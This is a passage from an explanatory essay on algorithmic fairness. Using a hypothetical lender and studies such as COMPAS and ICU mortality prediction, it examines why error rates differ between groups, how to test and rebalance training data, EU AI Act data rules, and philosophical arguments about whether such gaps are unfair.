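The hospital experiment suggests a cause other than group size or base rates. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from notes written in the first 48 hours, treating death as the positive outcome. Hispanic patients had the most accurate predictions, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 71%. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates, even though their base rates were similar, at 10.9% and 10.3%.

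Neither group size nor base rates explain this pattern, so a plausible cause is that outcomes are harder to predict for some groups than for others. The researchers therefore looked for kinds of patients whose error rates differed especially widely between groups. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and among cardiac patients from 5% to 20%. A hospital could start with these patients when looking for more informative features.

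Applying the same method to the income data showed that, among people in executive or managerial jobs, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54% and 46%, respectively. The gap may be larger among managers because the recorded features predict managers' pay better for men. If so, more detailed job categories could help.

### Where base rates enter the decomposition

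Noise in this sense includes the effect of base rates. The lender's original rule is optimal, so it has no bias or variance. The decomposition therefore attributes the whole 30-point gap in true positive rates to noise, even though the overall error rate is 20% in both groups. So a gap in noise does not prove that the features are less informative about one group.

The income data contain the same ambiguity. By a rough measure, the features are about equally informative for men and women, even though one method estimated the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Predicting a low income for everyone would be wrong for 30% of the men but only 11% of the women. Compared with that simple guess, the best predictor would remove between 37% and 67% of the errors for men and between 36% and 64% for women.

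The choice of measure matters for the lender too. Without credit records, its best guess would be wrong for 50% of group A and 32% of group B. The records reduce both error rates to 20%, which removes 60% of the errors in A but only 38% in B. Comparing groups with similar base rates, as in the hospital data, avoids this problem.

### Checking for each cause

The lender should first count the records in each cell, in both its training and test data. If it sets aside a tenth of its files for testing, it will have 400 repayers from A and 64 from B. The 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points for A's true positive rate of 80% and 12 points for B's rate of 50%. The margin for the 30-point gap between these rates is about 13 points, so the gap is clearly real, but a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

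The gap in a published result can be smaller than its margin of error. In the income experiment, the false negative rate was 38.8% (±2.6 points) for men and 44.8% (±6.4 points) for women. The gap is 6 points, with a combined margin of about 7, so these figures alone do not establish that the rates really differ.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, show how to plan a large enough test. For each person sampled from a group, the variance of the estimated true positive rate (TPR) is:

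σ² = TPR × (1 − TPR) / base rate

A low base rate increases the variance because fewer of the people sampled are positives. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs a total sample of:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × (σ_A + σ_B) / gap)²

With the lender's base rates and true positive rates of 80% in A and 70% in B, the auditor would need a sample of about 1,490 people. The formula applies when the auditor divides the sample in proportion to σ, which here means taking 59% from B. If the auditor instead sampled applicants at random, only a fifth would come from B, and the sample would have to include about 2,890 people.

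The sample needed to detect a gap between groups grows quickly as the gap shrinks. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026) calculates this sample size for published face-recognition results. Detecting a gap of 14.8 percentage points between Asian women and men required a sample of 154, while detecting a gap of 0.33 points between Black women and men required 88,612. The paper proposes ranking classifiers by the required sample size, with a larger number meaning less bias.

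In a group with fewer than about 100 records, one person can noticeably change the rates. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues) describes a test of whether a gap is likely to be chance, and a way to stabilise a small group's estimates by blending its counts with scaled-down counts from a larger group. Blending reduced errors for all 15 measures tested on COMPAS and American survey data.

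Blending makes B's estimated acceptance rate steadier, but it also moves the estimate towards A's rate, which could partly hide a real gap in a fairness audit. Suppose the lender accepts three of eight repayers from B, a rate of 38%. Blending then adds counts equivalent to ten people from A, including five repayers, four of whom get loans. B's estimate rises to 7/13, or 54%.

### Testing at equal base rates

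The result of testing the lender's rule on groups with equal base rates, to see whether base rates cause the gap, depends on how the lender makes the rates equal. The table shows its fixed rule applied to different versions of group B.

| Group B in the test data | Base rate | Share with strong records | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
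| Original files | 32% | 20% | 50% | 5.9% | 80% |
| Defaulters removed at random | 50% | 28% | 50% | 5.9% | 89% |
| More applicants with strong records | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Random removal leaves a fixed rule's true and false positive rates unchanged, as in the experiments that removed positives. Positive predictive value rises here because the people removed are defaulters. Ma and colleagues likewise note that changing the sizes of the cells in validation data changes the overall error but not the gap in true positive rates, provided the people within each cell stay the same.

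Base rates could still be the cause even though random removal left the gap unchanged, because the removal didn't change the mix of records among B's repayers. When the lender instead gives B the same share of strong records as A, the mix within each outcome changes and the gap disappears.

Matching the features in this way is therefore the more useful test. If the gap disappears, it came from the groups' different mixes of features. If it remains, either the same features go with different outcomes in the two groups or the model treats the groups differently. In the bunched version of B, half the applicants already have strong records, as in A, and the 20-point gap remains. The test requires enough people in both groups with each combination of features.

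The lender can then vary the amount of training data while keeping the test data fixed. If B's errors keep falling as the training data grows, more files should help. If they level off, the lender can look for bias by trying a more flexible model or one that uses group membership. It can use group membership for diagnosis even if the law forbids using it for decisions. None of these checks can detect outcomes that the lender recorded wrongly.

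| Result | Likely explanation | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| The margin of error includes a gap of zero | Too few test records to tell | A larger test sample |
| The gap disappears when the groups have the same mix of features | Different base rates, arising from the mix of features | More informative features, or a decision about which fairness criterion to impose |
| The gap shrinks as training data grow | Variance | More records, especially from the group with few |
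| A more flexible or group-specific model shrinks the gap | Bias | That model, or different weights in training |
| The gap survives all of these changes | Features that are less informative for one group | Better features for that group |

More than one row may apply, and fixing one problem may reveal how much of the gap came from another.

### Reweighting and synthetic records

If the lender cannot collect more files, it can change how much each existing file counts in training. Full balancing makes all four cells count equally. A's repayers and defaulters number 4,000 each, so each repayer in B would count 6.25 times and each defaulter in B 2.94 times. Copying a record has the same effect as raising its weight, and neither adds information about people missing from the data. Giving each of 30 people in a cell a weight of 50 does not show what 1,500 different people would look like, and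 it can give one unusual person a large influence.

Synthetic records are meant to fill those gaps. SMOTE, a standard method, creates new records between similar real ones. ADASYN does the same but creates more where the outcomes are hard to tell apart. Ma and colleagues point out that perfect synthetic data would be equivalent to reweighting if the lender had unlimited data. With limited data, synthetic records can cover sparse regions better, and a pretrained generator can bring in outside information. But an inaccurate generator adds its own errors.

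They prove that full balancing reduces the gap in true positive rates if group B's positives are concentrated just below the threshold, along with other conditions similar to those of their two imbalance theorems. Neither group's base rate may exceed 50%. In outline, the result is:

reduction in gap ≥ κc/(w_A × w_B) × (base-rate term + group-size term + class term) − C√ε

The first two terms in brackets come from correcting unequal base rates and unequal group sizes. The class term comes from making positives as common as negatives, and is zero if A's base rate is already 50%, as it is for the lender. The last part accounts for imperfect synthetic data, where ε measures how far the synthetic data differ from real data and C is a constant. Because of the square root, cutting ε by three-quarters only halves this part.

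By a related theorem, the optimal predictor for the synthetic data has an error rate at most 2ε above the lowest possible on a population in which all four cells are equally common. On the real population, a classifier trained on the original data may still be more accurate.

Balancing can also leave the gap unchanged. In the lender's original files, it raises the score for strong records from 80% to 83% and the score for weak ones from 20% to 29%, but no decision changes. Balancing gives the cells equal weight but does not give A's and B's repayers the same features. Ma and colleagues prove that with more data and a better generator, the gap approaches the ideal balanced classifier's gap, which may be well above zero.

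In the version with rent payments, balancing raises the score from 43% to 69% for applicants who have weak credit records but pay their rent on time. The lender then accepts them, and the gap falls from 30 points to about one.

### Choosing how many records to add

Since equal cells are not always best, Ma and colleagues propose a method that searches for a better mix. It starts with no synthetic records and changes the amount in one cell at a time. It trains a classifier on each mix and tests it on held-out real records. It rejects any mix that reduces accuracy by more than a set amount, and keeps the remaining mix with the smallest gap. When no single change helps enough, it searches nearby mixes before stopping.

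They tested the method on the simulation in which ordinary training left a 28-point gap. The table gives averages over 200 runs, measured on test data with equal cells. The last column is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative.

| Training data | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy | Positive ranked above negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0 points | 61.9% | 77.1% |
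| Full balancing by reweighting | 23.6 points | 73.5% | 79.2% |
| Full balancing with SMOTE | 21.4 points | 75.6% | 81.3% |
| Adaptive reweighting | 16.7 points | 73.1% | 80.6% |
| Adaptive SMOTE | 14.5 points | 75.3% | 82.1% |

Every method helped, but a substantial gap remained. Accuracy improved more than ranking, probably because balancing also makes positives more common, which raises scores relative to the fixed threshold of one half. Results with synthetic data became unstable in the simulations with the most extreme shortages.

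Ma and colleagues also tried the adaptive method on COMPAS, comparing men and women and treating reoffending as the positive outcome. Full balancing reduced the gap, and the adaptive method reduced it further, mostly with its first change. When they then set a separate threshold for each group to limit the gap, full balancing sometimes gave worse predictions than the original data. The adaptive method gave better ones because the thresholds had a smaller gap to correct.

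### When extra records widen the gap

Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origins of Sampling Bias* that collecting more records from an under-represented group typically increased measured discrimination. This finding seems to contradict the results above.

In the main example, which uses Dutch census data, models were trained on 100 men and between 2 and 100 women, with 50 random samples for each number of women. Adding women at random widened the gaps between the sexes on every measure except one based on ranking. Other datasets and learning methods showed a similar pattern. Keeping 100 women and adding men also widened the gaps, but adding only women with positive outcomes narrowed them.

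These models could use sex as a feature, and sex influenced the predictions more as the data became more balanced. A model whose training data includes only two women can learn almost nothing specific to women, so its predictions for them are much like those for men. With 100 women, it can learn that women in the data have the positive outcome less often than men.

The lender's applicants with short credit histories show how this can happen. Of these applicants, 55% repay in group A and 35% in group B. A model that can use group membership but has very few files from B will tend to accept all applicants with short histories. With enough files from B, it learns to reject the ones in that group. It then makes fewer errors about them, but among repayers with short histories, the gap in true positive rates between the groups grows from zero to 100 points.

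Unlike Zhioua and colleagues' random additions, Ma and colleagues' balancing also equalises base rates. Adding only positives from the disadvantaged group brings base rates closer together too, and this reduced the gap in both studies. Ma and colleagues also exclude group membership from their models, which prevents a model from learning a group's lower base rate directly, although other features may still reveal it.

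The income experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which more data narrowed the gap, also excluded gender, but it began with 1,000 records, far more than the 102 to 200 people in the Dutch example. Together, the results suggest that more data move the gap towards that of the best available model. A small sample can hide a gap that the optimal predictor would have, or create one that it would not. Zhioua and colleagues observed both effects. Extreme under-representation reduced measured discrimination when the groups' base rates differed greatly, and increased it when the base rates were equal.

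A smaller gap in a small sample is therefore not evidence of a fairer model. Zhioua and colleagues recommend measures that combine both kinds of error, such as the overall error rate, because small samples distort them less. But these measures can miss differences between the two kinds of error, as the overall error rate does for the lender's original rule.

They also tested reweighing, a standard method that weights each combination of group and outcome so that the two are unrelated in the training data. For the lender, reweighing would give both groups a base rate of 46%, with each repayer in B counting 1.45 times and each defaulter in B 0.79 times. In versions of the data with base rates of 90% and 10%, reweighing brought measured discrimination close to zero, but only with a fairly large training set. Another method, which imposed fairness constraints during training, made discrimination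 worse when one group was extremely under-represented.

Zhioua and colleagues conclude that balancing outcomes in the data works better than adding members of a group at random. If the lender had lost the files of borrowers from B who repaid, adding repayers from B would correct the data. Otherwise, it would narrow the gap between the groups but worsen calibration.

### European rules on representative data

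Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets data requirements for high-risk systems, which include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have statistical properties suited to the groups on whom the system will be used. Developers must check the data for possible biases and gaps.

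These duties do not yet apply to the lender's kind of system. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The data-governance obligations are unchanged, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time.

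Article 10 sets no minimum number of records for each group and does not specify whether to use independence, separation or sufficiency. If a fifth of applicants belong to B, the lender's files represent the groups in the right proportions, yet its rule still rejects half of the B applicants who would repay. A training set with equal numbers from both groups would no longer match the population, so the lender would have to explain why that data suited its purpose and test the resulting classifier on data that resemble its real applicants.

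## Are unequal error rates unfair when base rates explain them?

The lender's original rule rejects half of B's repayers but only a fifth of A's. Neither European nor American law settles whether this is unfair, and philosophers and legal scholars have argued since the COMPAS dispute about whether such a gap wrongs anybody.

### The argument that the gap is fair

The lender could defend its rule like this:

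- A score means the same thing in each group.
- The lender applies one standard to everyone.
- The gap in error rates follows from the difference in base rates alone.
- When a gap follows from facts about the groups, the classifier does no wrong by producing it.

The last step is a moral claim. Hedden (2021) supports it with a thought experiment in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Each person receives a coin at random and goes to one of two rooms, also at random. Each coin has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. A program uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. The table assumes the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

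| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Heads wrongly predicted as tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| All errors | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The program satisfies calibration by group but violates the other ten statistical criteria that Hedden considers. Yet no other program could be expected to predict as well, and people's scores don't depend on which room they are in. Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness. The base rates are equal in this example, so the gaps between the rooms arise only because outcomes are easier to predict in room A.

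One such case refutes the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but it is weaker evidence about real groups. Hedden grants that race and gender, unlike rooms, have been the basis of oppression and influence how people behave. His conclusion is also only about predictions, and he allows that a decision-maker might have good reason to set different thresholds for different groups. A fair score therefore does not show that the lender's decisions are fair. *People Are Not Coins*, a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that his reasoning does not apply to most current automated decision systems, and that some of the criteria he rejects may be necessary for some of them.

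### A student with the wrong grade

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues more directly against equal error rates. He codes the undesirable outcome as positive, so his "false positives" are deserving people who get the worse result, like the lender's false negatives.

In his main example, a teacher grades papers from two sections of a course, each with 30 students. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, the numbers are reversed. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, including 2 by mistake, and 20 in section 2, including 4 by mistake. As a result, 10% of the papers that deserve an A in section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in section 2.

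Filbert, a student in section 2 who deserved an A and got a B, complains that the grading is unfair to his section. Long thinks Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about the gap in error rates between the sections. In section 1, the teacher would have graded his paper the same way, and a B would have had the same 20% chance of being wrong. More generally, Long argues that a higher error rate gives people no reason to wish they belonged to the other group. Without such a reason, nobody has a complaint about the gap, so the gap alone does not make the procedure unfair.

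The grades are not quite as even-handed as they look, because an A is less reliable in section 2, where 6 of the 10 As are correct, than in section 1, where 18 of the 20 are. If the teacher were equally likely to misjudge any deserving paper, the error rates would be equal. The deserving papers in section 2 must therefore be harder to recognise, as B's repayers are.

The loan example fully satisfies sufficiency. A repayer with a weak record would gain nothing by being in group A with the same record. But people who knew only that they would repay would rather be in group A, where 80% of repayers get loans. Whether the gap in error rates gives anyone grounds for complaint depends on whether we compare people with the same record or people with the same outcome.

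The philosopher David Gray Grant defends the comparison by outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, he uses "evidentiary unfairness" to describe how disadvantaged people struggle to show that they would succeed, because they often lack the features that predict success.

Long replies that equal chances for deserving people make sense when the decision-maker knows who they are. If an organiser knows that 50 men and 100 women all qualify for a trip with 120 places, a fair lottery gives each the same 20% chance of missing out. The lender doesn't know who will repay, so it can equalise repayers' chances only by treating people with the same score differently. This is a good argument against demanding equal error rates from a lender whose information is fixed, but it doesn't settle what information the lender should have.

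### What a score means in each group

Calibration compares scores with recorded outcomes, and the records may be less accurate for one group. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, gives an example from the 1970s, when Oklahoma let women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended the law with figures on drunk driving. In *Craig v. Boren*, Justice Brennan objected that police might arrest reckless young men but escort reckless young women home. The figures would then overstate the difference in behaviour between young men and young women.

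Long agrees that such errors matter, but he would correct the score rather than equalise error rates. Suppose a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants. If a court detained everyone with that score, a Black defendant would face a 40% chance of needless detention and a white defendant 20%. This would have the same effect as setting a lower threshold for detaining Black defendants. Equalising error rates could make matters worse, because biased records can also exaggerate the risk of a group with a lower recorded base rate.

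This reply works best when somebody can measure the bias, but a gap may still be a useful warning when nobody can. Hellman compares groups by the ratio of false positives to false negatives. She regards a difference in this ratio as a reason to suspect biased data or past injustice, but not as unfair in itself. For the lender, the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is 1 in group A and 0.12 in group B. This difference would justify an investigation, although in this example the records are correct and the lender weighs both kinds of error equally for everyone.

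The philosopher Lily Hu raised a different problem in 2025, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score that is calibrated for one pair of groups may not be for another. Suppose that in both A and B, half the applicants with strong records are young, and that 70% of these young applicants and 90% of the older ones repay. The score of 80% is calibrated for A and B, but it is too high for the young applicants and too low for the older ones. Hu concludes that only a perfectly accurate score could mean the same thing for every group. One response is to check calibration only for socially significant groups, but someone has to decide which groups those are.

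Hellman also doubts that calibration is the right test of fair treatment. She imagines a medical test given to 100 Greens and 100 Blues, with illness as the positive outcome.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| People who are sick | 66 | 38 |
| Positive results that are correct | 75% | 76% |
| Negative results that are correct | 70% | 72% |
| Sick people who test positive | 91% | 42% |
| Healthy people who test negative | 41% | 92% |

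A doctor should have about the same confidence in a result for either group, but the test misses most of the sick Blues and raises a false alarm for most of the healthy Greens. In Hellman's view, predictive values bear on what the doctor should believe, while fairness usually concerns what people do. Long's example of the miscalibrated COMPAS score partly answers this objection, because a court that acts on a score with different meanings for two groups treats those groups differently.

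### Whether one standard is enough

A common threshold treats people alike only if errors do similar harm in both groups. Long accepts that different harms can justify different thresholds. If members of B have fewer other sources of credit, for example, wrongful rejection may hurt them more. How far to lower their threshold would depend on the size of that harm, not on B's base rate. Of B's applicants with weak records, 20% repay, so lending to them would be justified only if a wrongful rejection were more than four times as bad as a default.

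Long also imagines officials using COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. The higher false positive rate for Black defendants would then benefit them. To equalise the rates, officials would have to raise the threshold for Black defendants and pay fewer of them. This is a strong objection to demanding equal error rates regardless of what the decision is for.

The base-rate explanation has less force if we compare error rates because of the burden that errors impose. In *Relative notions of fairness*, the fourth chapter of their textbook, Barocas and colleagues argue that wrongly denying people freedom or opportunity usually matters more morally than treating them too leniently. They add that the harm from releasing people who reoffend depends on the total number of such errors, not on how they are divided between groups. Applied to lending, this reasoning supports equal opportunity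 better than full separation, because it gives little reason to equalise the groups' false positive rates.

### What the lender could have known

Better information about B would close the gap in the loan example, so base rates alone do not explain it. The lender is partly responsible for the gap because it chose which facts to collect.

In a lending exercise, Reich used data from an American census survey to predict who would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. She compared people educated beyond high school with everyone else, and the base rates were about 93% and 89%, respectively. When she used only assets, debt and income, creditworthy people in the less educated group had a lower chance of acceptance at every threshold. She then added many more facts about that group, including family structure and food security, which reduced the mean squared error of its scores from 0.098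 to 0.092.

Reich also simulated how a profit-maximising lender would adjust its thresholds. Creditworthy people in both groups did better with the extra information than with group-specific thresholds, except when defaults cost the lender relatively little. The extra information improved accuracy only modestly, so even limited additional information can matter when many applicants are close to the threshold.

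The lender could sometimes reduce disparities without new data. Barocas and colleagues note that it often seems possible to train a similarly accurate model with smaller disparities. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports results consistent with earlier work suggesting that reducing false positives does not necessarily increase false negatives.

Lenders can object that better predictions cost money. *Relative notions of fairness* explains why society normally lets them decide how much to spend on accuracy. A lender required to be highly accurate might serve only the safest applicants or pass the cost of collecting data on to borrowers. But Barocas and colleagues think lenders deserve less deference when error rates are unequal, because one group then bears costs that the lender avoids.

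Long also holds that a calibrated procedure can be unfair if it exposes people to a greater risk of error than necessary. So there is some agreement that avoidable errors matter. The harder cases are those where no affordable information would close the gap, such as when most defaults follow unpredictable job losses.

### When past injustice explains the difference

Suppose group B's members have weaker credit records because banks refused to serve their parents. The lender did not cause this, but it may add to the harm by rejecting them. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that anyone dealing with victims of injustice has a moral reason not to carry that injustice into a new area of their lives, although other reasons can outweigh it.

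Hedden answers that the best remedy may lie outside the algorithm. He gives the example of a city that charges drivers at rush hour, which is hardest on poor commuters. The city could exempt them, but he thinks it would do better to keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners. Similarly, a government could compensate group B directly and leave the lender's scores unchanged.

The loan example partly supports this reply, because most of the extra loans under equal opportunity would end in default and so would be a poor way to compensate the borrowers. But Hedden's solution works only if somebody provides the other remedy. He accepts that this may be politically impossible, and that there can then be good reason to change or abandon an algorithm that is itself fair.

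Error rates are also a crude way to detect compounded injustice. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares policing systems based on historical crime data with systems based on cameras. If police are concentrated in minority neighbourhoods, both produce more false positives there, so error rates alone do not distinguish them. The paper proposes a counterfactual test of whether evidence would keep its value in a world without the injustice. Missed payments might still predict default in such a world, but a postcode that predicts default only because of past segregation would not.

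Wrongful rejection harms people who would have succeeded, whatever caused the base rates. *Relative notions of fairness* uses the rate of such errors as a rough measure of the burden on a group, since their effects can spread to families and communities. Rejecting many members who would have succeeded could keep a group behind if it already is. Barocas and colleagues caution that error rates cannot establish whether this is happening, because that is a question about cause and effect.

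Long accepts part of this argument. If wrongful detention does more harm in a community where it is common, this could justify a different threshold. But if the concern is harm to the community, the share of all its members who are wrongly rejected may be a better measure than the share of its repayers who are. The lender's gap is much smaller by that measure, with 16% of group B and 10% of group A wrongly rejected.

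### Three views of equality of opportunity

Much of this disagreement is about which differences between people a decision-maker may take into account. *Relative notions of fairness* distinguishes three views and links each loosely to a statistical criterion.

| View | What it requires | Closest criterion | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Similar treatment for people who are similarly qualified now | Similar decisions for people with similar features | Nobody |
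| Middle | Discounting differences in qualifications that past injustice caused | Several, including equal error rates | The decision-maker |
| Broad | Equal prospects in life for people of equal ability and ambition | Independence | Taxpayers |

The lender's defence relies on the narrow view of equality. Two applicants with the same record have the same chance of a loan, and the lender need not ask how they got that record. But narrow equality can be very easy to satisfy. An employer could hire whoever would accept the lowest pay and still satisfy it, as long as it treated equally desperate applicants alike.

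The main argument for equal error rates comes from the middle view. Barocas and colleagues assume that differences in ability and ambition average out across large groups, so a big difference in base rates suggests that people's circumstances have held them back. Unequal error rates then suggest that the classifier may be adding to their disadvantage. But lowering the threshold for everyone in group B would help members who suffered no injustice as much as those who did. Taken to its limit, the middle view could require a bank to make a large loan to somebody who cannot repay it.

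Independence is only loosely connected to the broad view, which is about people's lives as a whole and mainly concerns institutions such as schools. Equal selection rates for one kind of loan would not give children in both groups the same prospects.

### Predicting repayment and recognising faces

The base-rate defence applies to uncertain predictions about people who may differ in their qualifications. Face recognition, by contrast, is what *Relative notions of fairness* calls a perception problem, with little or no inherent uncertainty. When a phone checks whether the person holding it is its owner, there is already a correct answer. No difference in merit could justify locking one group's members out of their own phones more often, so unequal errors are much easier to condemn if they cause harm.

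The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of this kind of failure. The study found that facial analysis systems worked less well for women and people with darker skin, and especially poorly for dark-skinned women. The researchers traced the problem to training data with too few women and too few darker-skinned people. The gap in performance has since narrowed, which suggests much of it was avoidable.

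Medical diagnosis has features of both kinds of task. A patient is either sick or healthy now, and nobody earns a correct diagnosis by being better qualified, so differences in merit cannot excuse gaps in error rates. But symptoms and tests may leave real uncertainty about who is sick. Some gaps may therefore be unavoidable, as they are in lending, and the limits on what doctors can know sometimes excuse them.

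### When a large gap is a reason not to predict

In *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas and colleagues suggest that if base rates differ so much that large gaps in error rates would remain even with better data, predictive decision-making may itself be the problem. In that case, "perhaps we should scrap the system" or make deeper changes. They do not say how large the gap would have to be to justify this.

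The case for this is strongest when prediction diverts attention from the cause of the difference. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best an unclear relationship to what happens to people. He would judge systems in their organisational and political context. For example, a bank could discourage a random half of group B from applying without changing its selection rate, error rates or calibration for that group.

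But a lender that scraps its classifier must still decide who gets a loan. If it awarded the same 4,400 loans by lottery, every applicant would have a 44% chance. The share of repayers accepted would fall from 80% to 44% in group A and from 50% to 44% in group B. The gap would disappear, but repayers in both groups would be worse off, and expected errors would rise from 2,000 to about 4,960.

Returning the decision to people may not help either. Human predictions are subject to the same mathematical conflict between fairness criteria, and people can add their own biases. A study of bail decisions cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found that judges imposed cash bail against a risk score's recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

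Sometimes an institution can make the decision less harsh instead. For example, a lender can charge riskier borrowers more interest rather than reject them. This could help people just below the threshold, but not applicants with a 20% chance of repaying. To break even on them, the lender would have to earn four times as much from each repaid loan as it lost on each default.

Pre-trial detention is a better candidate for abolition, because a court can release defendants without predicting what they will do. Long rejects equal error rates as a measure of fairness, but he thinks abolishing most pre-trial detention is plausibly the fairest option. He argues that detaining people before trial is hard to justify even when the prediction about them is correct.
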